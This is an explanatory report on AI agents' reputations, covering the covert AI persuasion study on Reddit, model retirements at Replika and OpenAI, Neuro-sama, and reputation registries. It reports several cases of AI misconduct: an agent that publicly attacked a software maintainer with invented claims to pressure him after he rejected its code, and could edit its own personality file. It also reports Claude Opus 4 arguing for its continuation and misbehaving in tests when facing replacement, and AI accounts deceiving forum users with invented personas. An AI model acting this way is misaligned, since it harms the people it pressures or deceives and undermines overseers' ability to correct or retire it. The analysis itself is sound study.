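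Reddit banned every account involved. Its chief legal officer announced formal legal demands against the university and the research team, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers said the study was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, but they decided not to publish the results. The university said it would investigate.

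So the accounts lost their standing after disclosure, though the bans make it hard to tell whether members would have turned against them on their own. Some might have kept reading an AI that argued well. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier research has found no sign that labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Learning who wrote an argument about tax policy doesn't change how good the argument is, but a story about surviving rape loses its force once readers know it never happened.

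This may help explain why disclosure hurt the loan company's chatbot so much, since a borrower has to trust the seller, while a reader can judge at least part of an argument without trusting the writer. The two kinds of study also differ in many other ways, and seeing a label beforehand is different from discovering months later that someone fooled you.

The researchers were blamed for the study, though they couldn't keep the karma their accounts had earned. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", Retraction Watch reports. Her criticism and Reddit's legal threat were both aimed at the people who ran the accounts. A principal that hides behind invented people can lose its own reputation when the deception is discovered, even if none of the goodwill ever attached to its name. Truth Terminal's followers had no such deception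 to discover, because the account never pretended to be human.

### MJ Rathbun and the rejected code

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh to try to influence him. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, charting software that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The agent had proposed a change to make matplotlib slightly faster. Shambaugh had closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code, and because the maintainers had set the task aside for beginners.

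The agent responded with a 1,100-word blog post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reports that the agent had searched Shambaugh's past work and personal information for signs of hypocrisy. The agent accused him of prejudice, claimed that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It later apologized and kept sending code to other projects.

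The attack didn't get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine it ran on, so they wouldn't have merged it from a human either.

### Who was behind the agent

The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same program Kai Gritun offered to set up for customers. According to the statement Shambaugh published, the operator switched between models from several suppliers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

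The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they had responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally. The agent kept running for another six days.

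A file called SOUL.md set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His best evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub, the code-sharing website. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. That makes a human author unlikely, but the operator could still have sent a short instruction at any point. When Schneier (2026) drew attention to the case in *Malicious AI*, on his security blog, one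 reader objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. No outsider has been able to check the operator's account.

### How far the post travelled

The story reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, according to Longterm Wiki. The Wall Street Journal covered it, and months later *Actuarial Review* ran a feature titled *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. Somebody launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, much as a stranger had launched GOAT. Shambaugh suspects that opportunists launched it rather than the operator.

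Much of this attention went to Shambaugh's own account of what happened. He had to weigh the risk that a reply would spread the accusations against the risk that people would find only the agent's version. He spent hours writing a response on the day of the attack and believes it worked.

The agent's attack evidently did better with readers who hadn't seen what led up to it. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally in places that linked directly to its blog. On GitHub, where people could read the whole discussion, the comment in which the agent linked to its attack got 7 thumbs up and 245 thumbs down, by Longterm Wiki's count, or under 3% in favor. However, the two groups of readers weren't the same, and Shambaugh's estimate is an impression rather than a survey result.

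The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the case that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations, and the reporter apologized.

### How an unknown agent can hurt someone's reputation

MJ Rathbun had little or no reputation, and the post was interesting because it named Shambaugh, who did have one. It drew on his real public record, so readers could easily confirm parts of it, but checking the accusations meant reading a long technical discussion. An anonymous letter works in a similar way, but an agent can research and write one in minutes, and its operator can run a hundred agents at once.

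Fear of a bad reputation normally deters people from making false accusations. Shambaugh contrasts the agent with Ars Technica, which could lose readers and corrected its mistake. The agent's name became notorious, and maintainers who recognized it had good reason to refuse its code. But the operator stayed anonymous and could start again under a different name. The Zurich researchers belonged to a known university, so they faced an investigation and legal threats over accounts for which nobody could otherwise have been held responsible.

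The lasting damage to Shambaugh seems to have been small. He calls the attack "ineffectual", and the actuaries' magazine treats him as a hero. But he was unusually well prepared, because he knew at once that he was dealing with an AI agent, had little personal information online and could write a good public reply. Someone who first hears of such a post from an employer would be in a much worse position. Shambaugh worries that an AI system screening job applicants might find the post and repeat its claims without asking him. Nobody has reported that happening to him, but the false quotations in Ars Technica show how easily another AI tool can add to the confusion.

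### Getting to know the people who decide

Shambaugh had modest power as a decision-maker, because he and his colleagues decide what goes into widely used software. The agent could reach him easily, since anyone can propose a change, but he had no reason to keep listening once he had said no.

The beginners' task gave newcomers a way to form that kind of relationship. Shambaugh had spent longer finding and describing the problem than he would have needed to fix it himself, because someone who learns on a small task may stay and help for years. Bourdieu would see this effort as an investment in a future exchange of favors. Shambaugh considers it wasted on "ephemeral AI agents". MJ Rathbun was a poor investment because it started each session with no memory beyond its files, and it had stopped working on GitHub by the time Shambaugh published the operator's statement.

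Public officials have a similar reason to prefer people who will still be around next year. The revenue that lobbyists lost when a senator left office shows how much access is worth to a human. It doesn't show whether an official would give an AI agent the same access, which the persuasion experiments and the Reddit study didn't test either. The president of the National Parents Union did reply to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that was only a first contact that could have led to a relationship.

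An AI can also put pressure on officials it doesn't know by persuading the voters they answer to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns have begun to use AI to text voters. If a campaign sends the messages in its own name and keeps the list of phone numbers, it can switch models without losing contact with those voters.

A lobbying firm could also use AI to prepare its arguments and leave relationships with officials to its human staff. Even if an AI wrote everything a lobbyist said in a meeting, the official would be doing any favor for the lobbyist, who would keep the contact when the firm changed models.

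## What happens to users' loyalty when the model is replaced

When a company puts a new model behind an old name, the accounts, brand and customer records stay the same, but the character may change. Users who leave or protest were attached to something about the old model, while those who carry on as before were probably loyal to the company or the name. The AI Village's model swaps couldn't test this because each new model there had its own name.

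Three other cases come closer. Replika is an app for talking to an AI companion. ChatGPT kept its name when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model many users knew best. Neuro-sama is an AI character who plays games and chats on live video, and her developer keeps modifying her. None sells or raises money for someone else, but researchers have studied their users much more closely than any AI agent's donors or customers.

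### The change to Replika in 2023

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that roughly half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. They point out that such bonds are less one-sided than ordinary parasocial relationships, because a companion, unlike a television character, replies to the user immediately, personally and with apparent care.

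On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks. It also removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for users worldwide without warning. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, Replika's parent company, Luka, let people who had signed up before February 1 go back to the original version.

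De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used software to classify their tone.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

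The share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38% and stayed high for nearly a month. Nothing similar happened in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. The researchers read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled sad and found that 65 did express sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether.

These figures don't show how many people stopped using Replika, since some who ask for a refund may stay and some who leave may never post about it. Subscribers had also lost a feature they had paid for, which would annoy customers of any product.

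### Mourning a companion and devaluing the product

The same researchers used surveys to distinguish grief from ordinary disappointment. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things no longer existed and rate their reactions out of 100. Users expected to mourn Replika (64) more than a favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). They expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing Replika, but to mourn Replika more. In another survey, 101 users said they felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. Both surveys recruited from Replika's online communities, so they probably overrepresent devoted users.

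In an experiment, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. Some read that their companion would stay the same, and others that it would turn cold and reject their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original.

| Imagined update | Mourning with no way back | Mourning with a way back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
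| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Offering users a way back to the old model reduced mourning by 23% when the companion was cold. When nothing had changed, the offer increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

Participants also rated whether the companion was still the same one and how much less they now valued the product. De Freitas and colleagues estimate that the feeling of having lost the original companion added about 31 points to mourning and 37 to devaluation. But participants answered all these questions on one page, so people who were already upset may then have decided the companion had changed.

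A technical improvement can cause the same trouble. In a further experiment with 302 users, some imagined an update that made their companion much better at understanding language. Others imagined that an update let it talk to thousands more people and that it was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Both groups agreed that the update made the companion more capable. Mourning averaged 21 in the first group, 40 in the second, and 14 among people who imagined no change. A company that upgrades an agent to serve more customers at once might therefore want to avoid advertising the change to customers who felt special to the agent.

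### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until August 7, 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

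OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours and brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. But in late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts these switches among the changes that kept the protest going.

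OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after announcing the decision on January 29. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It had since given the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It said that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and that it wanted to focus on the models most people use.

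The 0.1% figure is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If it covers all ChatGPT users, it includes people on the free plan, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If, for example, one user in twenty had the choice, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could have picked GPT-4o. OpenAI's main point probably still holds, since most people with a choice had moved on.

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company adjusted GPT-5.1, one of GPT-4o's replacements, in response to GPT-4o's admirers, then removed it from ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after removing GPT-4o.

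### What the protesters wanted back

Protesters posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai and a second coder read 1,482 English-language posts by 381 accounts from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work, with some overlap. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The user could have given GPT-5 the same name, but that would not have made it the same companion to them.

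Many users objected to losing the choice itself. Among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also mentioned rights or consent, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The first group had only 31 posts, so Lai treats the result as suggestive. Expressions of grief showed no such pattern, so grief at losing a companion and objections to losing a choice were partly separate complaints.

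Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and gathered 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted them into categories that Wu had defined. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count under two headings:

- 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship.
- 31% cited the model's style or the quality of its answers.
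- 29% cited users' rights.
- 28% argued that no other model was an equivalent replacement.

Both studies describe people who protested publicly, and the accounts in Wu's study posted almost ten times on average, so the studies can't show how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's users. But the reasons the protesters gave don't support the view in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) that the protest was a grief reaction rather than a rational assessment of what users had lost. For example, a writer who built a working method around one model has lost something even if the next model scores higher on every test.

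Few protesters looked for alternatives, which were the main subject of only 2% of the posts Wu classified. Some users built their own versions before the deadline, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026). OpenAI still sold developers access to GPT-4o, but on February 17 it withdrew the version that was kept in line with the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so even a faithful copy would have reproduced an older GPT-4o than the one in ChatGPT.

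When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. GPT-4o's users mostly saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, which Lai calls "platform-bound companionship". They had almost no way to move GPT-4o to another platform, but they still put pressure on OpenAI.

### The cost of switching off a popular model

GPT-4o in ChatGPT had no social media account, wallet or donor list of its own. But users who liked it made it hard for OpenAI to remove it for good, so it remained available until 190 days after its first removal. A penalty on influence that survives a model's replacement would miss this kind of protection.

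An example with invented numbers shows why the protest could succeed in August and fail in February. Suppose an old model costs $2 million a month to keep running, and each subscriber who cancels costs the company $20 a month. The company should keep the model if more than 100,000 people would cancel over its removal. If 150,000 would cancel on the first day, the company gives in. If improved successors win most of them over during the next six months and only 40,000 would still cancel, it can retire the model and accept the loss. OpenAI hasn't published its actual figures.

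This could be ordinary customer pressure. Drinkers protested when Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, but that didn't mean the old recipe had power over the company. The same pressure works against safety, though, when a company needs to withdraw a model because it is unsafe. GPT-4o's defenders wanted to keep its warmth, which had worried OpenAI. The company rolled back an update to the model in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and later presented less "emotional reliance" as an advantage of GPT-5. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote in November 2025 that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon".

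### Whether the model sought the attachment

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This can happen even if the model has no desire to survive. If a company trains a model to give answers that people like, the model may become warm and agreeable, and users may become attached to it and defend it, even if nobody planned for them to defend it.

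The studies of #keep4o don't show that GPT-4o sought protection. Lai and Wu read public posts rather than conversations, so they couldn't have seen whether it encouraged anyone to protest. Researchers could test whether a model seeks protection by running simulated chats and telling it in half of them that its maker will soon retire it. If it became more affectionate or asked users to object in those chats, that would be evidence that it was seeking protection. If it was equally warm in both halves, that would suggest its warmth was a habit that training had produced for other reasons.

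Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4, faced with replacement, argued for its continued existence, mostly by ethical means, but misbehaved when it had no other option. Appealing to sympathetic users could seem ethical, although Anthropic doesn't report that Claude tried it. The tests are also weak evidence about whether a model would cultivate supporters in advance.

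Users who feel responsible for a model may object to its removal without the model asking them to. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises an analysis of 582 Reddit posts by Replika users. The analysis found that some users felt their companion had needs and emotions that they had to look after.

Accidental attachment can still affect which models survive. If companies keep the models that users defend and retire the rest, developers will have a commercial reason to copy the traits that led users to defend them. Later models could then become harder to withdraw, even if none of them tried to be.

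### What Anthropic promised in 2025

In commitments published on November 4, 2025, Anthropic listed "costs to users who value specific models" among the drawbacks of retiring models, along with the risk that a model will resist. The company promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not commit to acting on them.

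In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic responded with a support page on moving between models. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

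Storing a replaced model's weights makes it possible to bring the model back, but users can't talk to it in the meantime. In the Replika experiment, people could themselves take up the option that reduced mourning. Anthropic says it is exploring ways to keep selected models available, but that the cost and complexity grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves. For now, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page for developers, says that users who value a specific model "must migrate to new versions".

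### Neuro-sama's audience and income

Neuro-sama began as a bot that played a rhythm game. On December 19, 2022, a British programmer known as Vedal relaunched her with the ability to talk. She is a VTuber, a streamer who appears as an animated character. Most VTubers have a human performer, but a language model writes Neuro-sama's lines. She streams on Twitch, a live video site, and on Bilibili, its Chinese counterpart.

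| Date | Twitch audience or subscriptions |
|---|---|
| January 11, 2023 | Almost 100,000 followers |
| June 2023 | 5,700 viewers on average |
| January 1, 2025 | 84,904 subscriptions in about three hours |
| December 23, 2025 | 118,989 subscriptions in about two and a half hours |
| January 2, 2026 | More than 162,000 active subscribers, the most on Twitch |
| January 5, 2026 | 126,273 subscriptions during another record event |
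| January 2026, at its peak | 343,215 active subscribers |

The figure for January 2, 2026, comes from Net Influencer's *AI-Generated Streamer Neuro-sama Becomes Twitch's Most-Subscribed Channel*, which credits Cybernews. *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987's AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer* (Horetski, 2026) reports that Jynxzi, a human streamer, had overtaken the channel by January 26.

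Subscriptions last a month, and viewers can buy them for one another, so the totals are a better measure of recent spending than of how many viewers are loyal. Most of these records come from an annual event in which donations extend the stream. In January 2025, over 18,000 of the 84,904 subscriptions came from a promotion for the game Valorant.

The money goes to Vedal. PCGamesN's *With Valorant's help, this AI VTuber just beat a massive Twitch world record* notes that viewers gave the subscriptions to his channel, vedal987. Tubefilter's *Meet the AI VTuber who just set a Twitch world record* estimates that he may have earned over $200,000 from that event. He can also switch off Neuro-sama's filters or change her code. Twitch has the final say over the channel, which it banned for two weeks in January 2023 for hateful conduct. Most people blamed the ban on Neuro-sama's remarks, including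 one that denied the Holocaust.

### How much of the audience comes for Vedal

Vedal has changed Neuro-sama many times under the same name. Around the time of the ban, he strengthened her filters and began selecting her training data by hand. She has since had three 2D avatars and a 3D one, and has begun singing. Vedal has declined to explain on stream how her speech model works, so outsiders can't compare her audience before and after a particular model swap. They can't make that comparison for Truth Terminal either.

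Neuro-sama's audience has kept growing despite the changes to her. In a 2026 study of online comments about her, Hu and Freeman found that many viewers treat technical updates as psychological growth. Vedal does some of this work on developer streams, where he debugs her code and takes suggestions. This probably helps, because viewers see the same character before, during and after a repair.

Fans also value her predictable personality, however chaotic her jokes are. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 fans and interviewed 12 for *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*. They conclude that her consistency made her seem authentic to fans more than any resemblance to a human did. They recruited survey respondents through fan groups and offered plush toys as prizes, so the survey is weak evidence about casual viewers.

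Viewers had encouraged Vedal to appear more often, and he became a regular part of the show. About 42% of the fans in the survey had spent money on Neuro-sama. Of those, over three quarters said they spent it both to show affection for her and to support Vedal's work. We can't tell from these answers how many would pay for either reason alone.

Two events in January 2026 offer some evidence. On January 5, while Vedal was absent, the channel broke the Twitch record for a "hype train", a burst of viewer spending that climbs through levels, by reaching level 126. But a human streamer, Camila, had urged viewers on by promising to commission a new avatar for Neuro-sama, among other things. Four days later, Neuro-sama's "twin sister", Evil Neuro, hosted another attempt on the same channel, which ended at level 72. So the spending didn't depend on Vedal being present, and appearing on his channel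 didn't guarantee a character a record. The second attempt might also have fallen short because fans had run out of money.

Vedal could find out more by randomly choosing days to stream by himself, have Neuro-sama stream by herself, or stream together, then comparing how many regular viewers came and paid. His best protection against losing the audience may be that viewers see the two as a pair, so a familiar human would still be there if her model changed.

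### How much loyalty survived

None of the three cases gives a proper retention rate, because nobody has published figures for the same users before and after a change.

| | Replika | GPT-4o | Neuro-sama |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stayed | The app and the user's companion | ChatGPT and the user's account | Name, personality and channel |
| What changed | The companion's response to intimacy | The model and its style | Filters, training data, avatars and skills |
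| Warning | None | None in August 2025, two weeks in 2026 | Viewers watch some of the work |
| Way back | After seven weeks, for earlier users | Quickly, for paying users, until February 2026 | None reported |
| Human whom users see beside the AI | None | None | Vedal |
| Evidence of loyalty afterwards | Posts about refunds rose from 3 to 321 | Most usage moved to GPT-5.2 | Followers grew from about 100,000 to over a million |

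OpenAI seems to have kept most of its customers, though some who stayed did not transfer their affection to the new model. It is unclear how many users Replika lost. Neuro-sama's growth looks like the best result of the three, but new followers could have offset the loss of old ones.

Continuity of character explains much of the difference. Many Replika and ChatGPT users said that someone had gone, even though they still had the same companion or product. Neuro-sama's viewers accepted new avatars and skills because they still recognised her. Her changes were also easier to accept because most of them added something, and because an audience that watches an entertainer together is less vulnerable than a person who confides in a companion alone.

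Warning alone did little to calm users. Wu found that posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February, which came with two weeks' notice, rather than around its first removal in August, which came with none. The notice gave protesters time to organise, and the second removal was meant to be final. Letting users keep the old model for a while probably helped more, because they could switch when they were ready. By January, few still chose it each day.

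When the model changes, users can stay loyal to a human they already associate with the agent. Viewers can ask Vedal what he altered and decide whether they trust him, whereas a Replika user in February 2023 had only a companion that kept changing the subject. A charity that runs an agent under a persona could introduce a named member of staff to regular donors well before a switch, and for a while afterwards let anyone ask for the old model back.

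## Rules and records that tie an agent's reputation to its principal

Whoever controls a well-regarded agent can profit from its reputation by earning fees from satisfied customers for years, or by cheating everyone who trusts the agent and starting again under a new name. The maintainers who accepted Kai Gritun's code couldn't tell which the agent's operator intended. The choice depends on how hard it is to get a new name, how long a reputation takes to rebuild, and whether anyone can find the person responsible.

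### When it pays to abandon a good reputation

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice mathematically. It describes an agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1, the agent's average rating (F) and a measure of how much of a track record supports that rating (M). Together they determine v, the money customers entrust to the agent in each period. Customers entrust nothing to an agent with a perfect rating but no history, or to one with a long history of terrible ratings.

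In each period, the agent or the person controlling it chooses between two actions:

- **Staying honest.** The agent earns a fee f on every dollar it handles. It also decides how much to spend on the quality of its work, which affects its next rating.
- **Cheating.** The agent keeps a share θ of the money it handles, pays a cost κ to get back into the market, and starts again with almost no reputation.

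A dollar in the next period is worth β dollars now, where β is less than 1. Cheating pays when:

θv − κ + β × (value of starting again) > fv − cost of quality + β × (value of keeping the reputation)

A better reputation raises both sides of this inequality, because it makes future business more valuable but also puts more money within the agent's reach. Gatta and colleagues show that either effect can be larger, so an agent may become more tempted to cheat as customers trust it more.

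Suppose an agent with a perfect reputation handles $100,000 a month. With the baseline settings in *Tempting the Agent*, it earns a 6% fee ($6,000) and could steal 70% ($70,000). Returning under a new name costs $5,000, and a newcomer handles only $1,000 a month. For simplicity, assume ratings change so slowly that each agent's business stays about the same size. Spending on quality can then be left out of the calculation, because one month's work hardly affects the rating.

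If the controller values a dollar received next month at 90 cents today, the fees from staying honest are worth $6,000 / (1 − 0.9) = $60,000. Cheating brings in $70,000, less $5,000 for the new name, plus $540 for the newcomer's future fees, or $65,540, so the controller earns more by cheating. At 95 cents, staying honest is the better choice because it is worth $120,000, compared with $66,140 for cheating.

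The difference comes from the cost of waiting. A controller who postpones the theft by a month earns another $6,000 in fees. At 90 cents, the delay reduces the value of the $70,000 by $7,000, so stealing now is better. At 95 cents, the delay costs only $3,500, so waiting another month is always better.

| | Next month's dollar is worth 90 cents | Next month's dollar is worth 95 cents |
|---|---|---|
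| A new name costs $5,000 | Cheats if it handles more than $44,600 a month | Never cheats |
| A new name is free | Always cheats | Cheats if it handles less than $26,600 a month |

Free names do the most harm among small agents. A newcomer with $1,000 of business can steal $700 every month, each time under a different name, which is far more than a $60 fee. An impatient controller with an expensive name instead stays honest while the agent is small and cheats once it succeeds. Customers who choose the agent with the best record would then be choosing the one most likely to cheat them.

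A controller may be impatient because the agent might not last. A 10% chance each month that a supplier will withdraw the agent has the same effect as valuing next month's dollar at 90 cents. The iLands agents could run out of tokens within weeks, so they had an even shorter expected future.

None of these numbers comes from a real market. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer and found that the simplified calculation was accurate when ratings moved very slowly but less accurate as they moved faster. The result also depends on the 70% figure, because with a 6% fee and a 90-cent dollar, a better reputation increases the temptation only if the agent can steal more than 60% of what it handles. The AI Village agents could steal almost nothing, because the donation websites paid the charities directly. Preventing agents from handling money may therefore do more good than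 any rating system.

### Making someone pay for the loss

Suppose customers know which company is behind the agent and can sue it. In the example where cheating pays, it comes out only $5,540 ahead of honesty. An 8% chance of having to repay the stolen $70,000 would cost the company $5,600 on average, so honesty becomes the better choice. The company would probably also lose customers in its other lines of business, which an anonymous controller doesn't have.

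Verification works only if the company has something to lose. If a controller can set up an empty shell company for $500, the company's name is cheap to replace. A newcomer that handles $1,000 a month could steal $700, pay $500 for the next shell and keep $200, more than the honest fee of $60. Whoever checks identities therefore has to look for the company's owners, or for assets and insurance that could cover a claim.

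When nobody can identify the controller, a deposit can provide some of the same deterrence. Gatta and colleagues consider a system where the agent locks up money in proportion to its business and loses it after misconduct. A 10% deposit on $100,000 is $10,000. If tying up that money costs 3% a month, honest income falls by $300 a month and is worth $57,000 in total. Cheating is now worth about $55,500, so the deposit is just large enough to make honesty more profitable.

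Deposits have two drawbacks. Someone must decide whether the agent cheated, which is easy when money disappears but difficult when a customer says the research was poor. In the model, honest agents also put less effort into their work as the deposit grows, because each additional customer earns them less. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

The penalty also depends on how much of its reputation an agent keeps after misconduct. An agent that has to start from nothing loses more than one that keeps its name with a slightly lower average rating. If a rating system counts a theft as one bad review among hundreds of good ones, it does little to deter an established agent from stealing.

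### Giving the agent its own identity

ERC-8004 is a technical standard that gives AI agents an identity and a public record on the Ethereum blockchain. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the first version in August 2025 so that agents from different organizations could find one another and decide whom to trust. The system went live on January 29, 2026. It includes a reputation registry, a shared record that links ratings of past work to an agent's identifier.

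To register an agent, its owner creates a token, a numbered entry on the blockchain that someone can own. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description of its services and the addresses where others can reach it. Nobody checks who the owner is. Gatta and colleagues distinguish the identity that the token provides within the system from one that leads to an accountable person.

Under Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, a client rates an agent by posting a number with labels that indicate what it measures. An earlier draft allowed ratings only from clients the agent had authorized, but the version in use lets anyone post one except the agent's owner and operators. Requiring authorization would have kept out some strangers who had never used the service, but it would also have let an agent block ratings from clients it expected to complain.

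The owner can sell the token or give it away, and the ratings go with it. A charity could replace its fundraising agent and keep the ratings by putting another agent behind the same token. But a fraudster could also buy an honest agent's token and use its record to find victims. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would prevent such sales by making identities impossible to transfer.

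Even with a ban on sales, an owner could install a different model, which would change the agent's abilities but not its history. A customer who reads the old ratings may then expect work that the new model can't do.

A client can revoke a rating, but it stays visible, marked as withdrawn. Anyone can attach a reply to a rating, such as evidence of a refund. The registry has no procedure for removing dishonest agents because its designers wanted every agent to have an identifier that no authority can censor.

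### What the registries contain

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) up to May 13, 2026. They also looked for Sybil attacks, in which one party pretends to be many.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
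| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no declared payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of roughly 173,000 registered agents declared a service that anyone could use, and many of the rest were placeholders. Just 76 reviewers posted all 29,444 ratings on BNB Smart Chain, and one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

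Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as a possible group if their accounts were first funded by the same account, directly or through intermediaries. A shared funder doesn't prove a common owner, since a company might fund accounts for unrelated users. But many of the largest groups also gave the same scores with the same labels to one agent after another, which unrelated users would be unlikely to do.

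Removing the flagged ratings would leave 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no ratings. Among agents that also had other ratings, flagged ratings typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so flattery doesn't explain all of this activity.

The numbers are also hard to compare because the same field holds ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. A 4 may be a better mark than a 70, so averaging them is meaningless.

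Even on a common scale, a simple average is easy to manipulate. To raise an agent's average from m to a target T, a fraudster needs this many perfect scores of 100:

number of fake ratings = existing ratings × (T − m) / (100 − T)

An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten perfect scores to reach 90, which would cost about 2.7 cents on the Base blockchain. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one perfect score.

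Because the system sets almost no limit on the size of a rating, an attacker can do still more damage with a single extreme one. The most frequently rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. If an honest customer whom the agent had robbed rated it zero, its average would still be 99.8.

So far, little money seems to depend on these scores. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments that the researchers could attribute to it. That is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, but so little that fraud would hardly be worth the effort. Xiong and colleagues didn't investigate whether anyone had lost money because of a false score. Their findings are a warning about what would happen if valuable work came to depend on the system as it stands.

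They recommend using the median rating instead of the average, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and limiting the influence of each principal rather than each account. One absurd rating would barely change the median of 1,552 ratings. Requiring evidence of payment would make fake ratings more expensive, although a fraudster could still pay their own agent and get most of the money back. Limiting each principal's influence would stop someone with a thousand accounts from having a thousand votes, but only if the registry could identify which accounts belonged to the same principal.

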